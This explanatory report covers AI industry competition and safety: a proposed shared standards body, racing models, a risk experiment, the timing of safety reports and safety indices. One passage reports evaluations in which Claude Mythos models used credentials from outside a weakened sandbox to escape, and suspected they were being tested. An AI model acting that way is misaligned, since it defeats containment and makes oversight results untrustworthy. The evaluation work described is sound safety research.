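Google, OpenAI and Anthropic say they want to develop common standards. Hassabis proposed a US-backed standards body in July, and The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already in talks before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

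The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. It would mainly turn the companies' public safety promises into practical benchmarks, and it would also help developers test advanced models before release. ETV Bharat reported that the founders were also considering whether it should test models itself. They had approached two former White House officials, Sriram Krishnan and Arati Prabhakar, as possible leaders.

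If SAFA does test models, it could settle the disagreement in the two-company example. One tester would put the same questions to both models, so neither company could claim to be more protective based on its own measurements. A shared benchmark would help even without a shared tester, because a clause about "comparable safeguards" means very little without a definition of "comparable".

The companies have taken the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, as their model. FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. It can fine brokers or expel them from the industry, and most brokers that deal with the public have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

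SAFA would start without most of this. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the laboratories had first wanted federal oversight but by late September were planning to go ahead without it. A company that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably leave, and Meta could ignore them from the start. The founders would also pay, or at least choose, the people who judge their models.

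They are not waiting because people in the industry worry that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already evaluates models, lacks the expertise and money to examine the most complex systems properly. A private body could pay higher salaries and start sooner. It might also give legislators tested standards to adopt later, which companies could then no longer avoid by not joining the body.

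SAFA was still a plan in late September. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the founders hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies, which compete for the same customers, would then have to agree on which tests a model must pass, probably while at least one of them had a new model waiting for release.

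## Does competition reduce safety effort? Models and measurements

Plans for a shared standards body are based on the assumption that competition leads AI companies to do less safety work. This is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can observe a company launching the same AI model with and without a rival. Researchers have mostly used mathematical models instead, and the results depend heavily on the models' assumptions.

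### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

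A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake, the runner-up has to set its safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses safety level s, overtaking is worth just under s − Δ to the runner-up, because that is its chance of success. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The runner-up will overtake if that is worth more than staying behind, so the leader can raise its safety level only until the two are equal, at s = Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

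The lead has the same units as safety, so a lead of 0.1 equals the speed a team would gain by giving up a tenth of full precautions.

| | Large lead (0.8) | Small lead (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1 | Safety 0.8, disaster 20% | Safety 0.1, disaster 90% |
| Enmity 0.5 | Safety 1, disaster 0% | Safety 0.2, disaster 80% |

With a small lead and an enmity of 1, a leader who chose a more careful safety level of 0.3 would lose, because the runner-up would drop to just under 0.2 and win. The runner-up prefers a just under 20 percent chance of success to letting a rival succeed.

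In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, adding rivals raises the chance of disaster when all the teams know each other's capabilities, because the top two teams are then likely to be closer in capability. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a set maximum. With a maximum of 1 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five. If the maximum is 4, so that skill matters much more than risk-taking, the chance for two teams falls to 23 percent.

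Knowledge of capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. If two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 50 percent in the first case and from 23 percent to zero in the last. A team that knows a rival is right behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead, while a team without that knowledge chooses precautions that suit an average race.

Several of the model's assumptions fit Google or Microsoft badly. For example, it assumes a single winner, but the leader in AI keeps changing. Gemini 4 Carbon led a widely used ranking by one point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon passed it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

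The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once. According to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 44 major models between them in 2026 up to 18 November. Each company therefore made the choice many times and could respond to what the others had done.

The model also leaves out lawsuits and reputation. It assumes that a disaster harms the team that caused it no more than it harms the others, whereas Microsoft stood to lose office customers over Recall. It also assumes that precautions only slow a team down. In a forum discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, one reader objected that developers need some kinds of safety for their products to work at all. Meta's agent was a worse product, as well as a less safe one, when it led people to fraudulent shops.

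These objections are weaker if a company believes that the next model will decide who wins, perhaps because the model will improve itself. The company would then behave as if there were one prize and one decision, even if its belief was wrong.

### When customers and courts reward safety

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, agreed in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that competition could make AI companies invest too little in safety. But they asked why this doesn't happen in every industry where being early is profitable. Although drug companies race each other to market too, the three argued that customers, courts and regulators have made unsafe medicines expensive for the companies that sell them.

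Customers who know that a product is unsafe pay less for it or refuse to buy it. A company that harms people loses its reputation, pays damages and may bring regulation on itself. If these consequences are serious enough, a profit-seeking company will test properly even with a rival close behind.

Reputation, regulation and liability give a company a financial reason to make its product safe only under certain conditions. The company and its customers have to know how dangerous the product is. The people it harms must be customers or have some other way to make the company pay. The company has to expect to be in business long enough for its reputation to matter, and regulators and courts have to keep up with the technology. The damage also can't be much larger than what the company can pay, because it has no financial reason to worry about losses beyond bankruptcy.

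Askell and colleagues doubted that AI met these conditions. Even developers struggle to predict how a neural network will fail, and many of the people AI harms have never bought it. Recall came fairly close, since researchers could show customers exactly what it stored. Muse did not meet the conditions when it read Signal messages, because the people who wrote them might never have used Muse.

Armstrong and colleagues left liability out of their model, but adding it changes the result a lot. In the race with an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.1, suppose a winner that causes a disaster must pay damages of 1, equal to the value of success. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up has to drop to about 0.5 to overtake. It would then be equally likely to gain 1 or lose 1, an expected gain of zero, so it stays behind. Liability thus lowers the chance of disaster from 90 percent to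 40 percent.

If the leading company can pay only a tenth of those damages before it goes bankrupt, its safety level is only about 0.19, and the chance of disaster is 81 percent. Insurance could help. An anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, suggested that developers form a jointly owned insurance company and police each other through it. Each developer would have a good reason to check on the others, because it would lose money if one of them had an accident.

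Askell and colleagues also questioned how large the advantage of being first is. A company that arrives later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer rules. If the advantage is small, companies have less reason to cut safety work to gain it.

### Newer models and an experiment

Some recent models let companies make repeated decisions rather than a single one. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed of development at any time, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. If the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both companies face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

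The companies race if the risk from racing is low. If it is high, at least one company would do better to slow down even if its rival did not, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow by 10 percent a year, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. Keeping pace with safety research is then more profitable for both if the risk from racing is above 5 percent a year. But at intermediate levels of risk, racing and keeping pace are both equilibria, so the companies can get stuck in a race that neither wants.

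This result is more hopeful than Armstrong and colleagues', but it depends on the disaster ruining the companies themselves. In this model, the companies have no reason to slow down to prevent an accident that hurts only other people.

The models also differ on openness. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down together is harder if companies can hide what they have built, because one can gain a larger lead before the other responds. In the earlier model, knowledge is dangerous because a team can use it only to cut its own precautions. In the newer model the race continues, so a company can also use that knowledge to check that its rival has slowed down. AI companies release new systems every few weeks, so the newer model describes them better. It supports giving outside evaluators access to unreleased systems.

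Companies can't choose how much safety research to do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, or in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models two identical players. Both are therefore more informative about speed than about safety effort. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work on safety effort by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that dividing an industry among more competitors shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. *Prizes* also separates competition between laboratories from impatience and from the danger that each laboratory imposes on others. The distinction is useful because a laboratory with no rivals can also be impatient.

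Experiments on this question are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game about developing AI. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent. Each game lasted at least five rounds, then had a one in five chance of ending after each round.

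The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the decisions of 338 players. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were nearly twice as high after an opponent had done so.

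The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind took more risks, but this effect was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis and was not significant in another. The experiment also can't show that competition reduces safety, because every player competed under the same rules. It does suggest that people copy a rival's recklessness, and this is a good reason to worry about the clauses on rivals in company policies.

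### How soon the safety report appears

The delay between a model's release and its safety report is one of the few things outsiders can measure. The table uses dates from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), and Google's and Meta's reports.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Days between | Did outsiders test it first? |
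|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 9 November 2026 | By 11 November | 2 at most | Yes, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 17 November 2026 | 17 November | 0 | Yes, including SecureBio |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026, to selected users | October | 1 to 31 | Yes, before the public release |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 8 April 2026 | 28 April | 20 | Yes, including an outside red team |

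Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) named Fable's outside testers. Anthropic dated its card for the previous version, Fable 5.1, to 1 September, the day it released that model. By contrast, Amazon published its 2025 paper on Nova Premier about three months after releasing the model.

Competition doesn't always delay safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs promptly in an unusually competitive month. According to TecAdmin, they and Google all launched flagship models within ten days. California's disclosure law is a likely reason the reports were prompt. Before it took effect, Google took three weeks to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

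The delay measures how long people used a model before they could read about its risks. It doesn't measure how long the testing took.

SecureBio, which tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, had 18 days to test GPT-6.2 Astra, but only a week with the versions that OpenAI was considering for launch. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates. SecureBio got access on 26 October and gave OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

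The testing led to a change in the model. OpenAI had given SecureBio one early version without the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests. That version rarely refused to help evade the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so customers would probably have had some protection anyway. Still, a tester who got access on launch day could not have prompted this fix before the public had the model.

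A report published on launch day can also be incomplete or wrong. About two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's release, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* described new results from the UK AI Security Institute. Without its public guardrails against cyberattacks, the model had broken into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The institute had spent five months building the network and expected it to defeat every model released in 2026. Anthropic had to correct its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which had wrongly described the data used to train the model for one benchmark.

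Readers may also reject a company's conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, complained in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic's system card was "gaslighting" readers about a risk of autonomous AI. A better comparison would examine whether outsiders can verify what the cards claim. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* did this for cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

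Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them tasks that, in most cases, they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The rate fell while Anthropic was competing hard with OpenAI and Google, which is evidence against the view that competition always makes models less safe. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

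### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's safety index grades companies rather than models. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that an independent panel of experts assessed safety practices for the winter 2025 edition, partly from the companies' answers to a survey. The July 2026 edition, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. It converts the grades into scores from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

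| Area (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |
| Overall score | 2.66 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | 2.01 (C) | 1.32 (D+) |

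Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the winter edition, OpenAI had dropped from C+ to C and Meta had risen from D to D+. The reviewers also found that all four companies in the table had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

The companies closest to the lead got the best grades, although Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that close rivals at the front will cut safety work. The grades don't refute the model, because Anthropic and Google can afford large safety teams and face more public scrutiny than Mistral does, and all of the companies might do more safety work without competition.

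The index compares companies' promises and disclosures better than it compares their models' behaviour. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use. More indicators concern information sharing than any other area, so a company can earn points on many of them by describing a mediocre process well. The grades also depend heavily on the panel's judgement, since experts can reasonably disagree about what separates a C from a C+.

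The grades also go out of date quickly. The winter edition used evidence only up to 8 November 2025, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *AI Safety*, so it missed Gemini 3 Pro. The July edition came out before OpenAI's pauses and before Google moved its responsibility team. It doesn't grade Microsoft, Amazon or Apple.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Medicine, unlike AI, has a long public record of review decisions and their outcomes. In 1992 the Prescription Drug User Fee Act introduced fees from drug companies to fund faster reviews, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) began working to deadlines. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of research on the agency, reports that Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that decisions clustered just before the deadlines, and that this timing was associated with more safety problems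 once the drugs were on sale.

One explanation is that reviewers hurried to meet the deadline and missed things. Another is that drugs with complicated evidence take longer to review and are more likely to cause problems later, in which case the deadline did no harm. Critics also disputed the study's data, so its estimate of the size of the effect may be unreliable.

The study is most relevant to a fixed launch date, like the one OpenAI's testers had to meet for GPT-4o. If experienced reviewers at a public agency make worse decisions as a deadline approaches, company employees probably do too. The pressure on employees may be stronger, because their company sells the products they review, while the FDA doesn't sell drugs. The FDA also consults outside advisory committees and usually follows their votes. When it departs from their advice, it is usually to be more cautious. Google, by contrast,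 launched Bard against the advice of two reviewers.

The comparison exaggerates the danger in other ways. A company can correct a hosted model overnight, but no one can correct a pill that a patient has already swallowed. An AI company can also move its own launch date, as Meta did with Muse, whereas the FDA's deadlines come from an agreement about how quickly it should work.

A similar study of AI would need data on when testers received the final version of each model, when the company had planned to launch it, and how many serious incidents followed. The 44 models released in 2026 would be enough to start with. SecureBio has published its testing dates for GPT-6.2 Astra, but companies rarely publish theirs, and AI has no equivalent of the FDA's record of withdrawn drugs.
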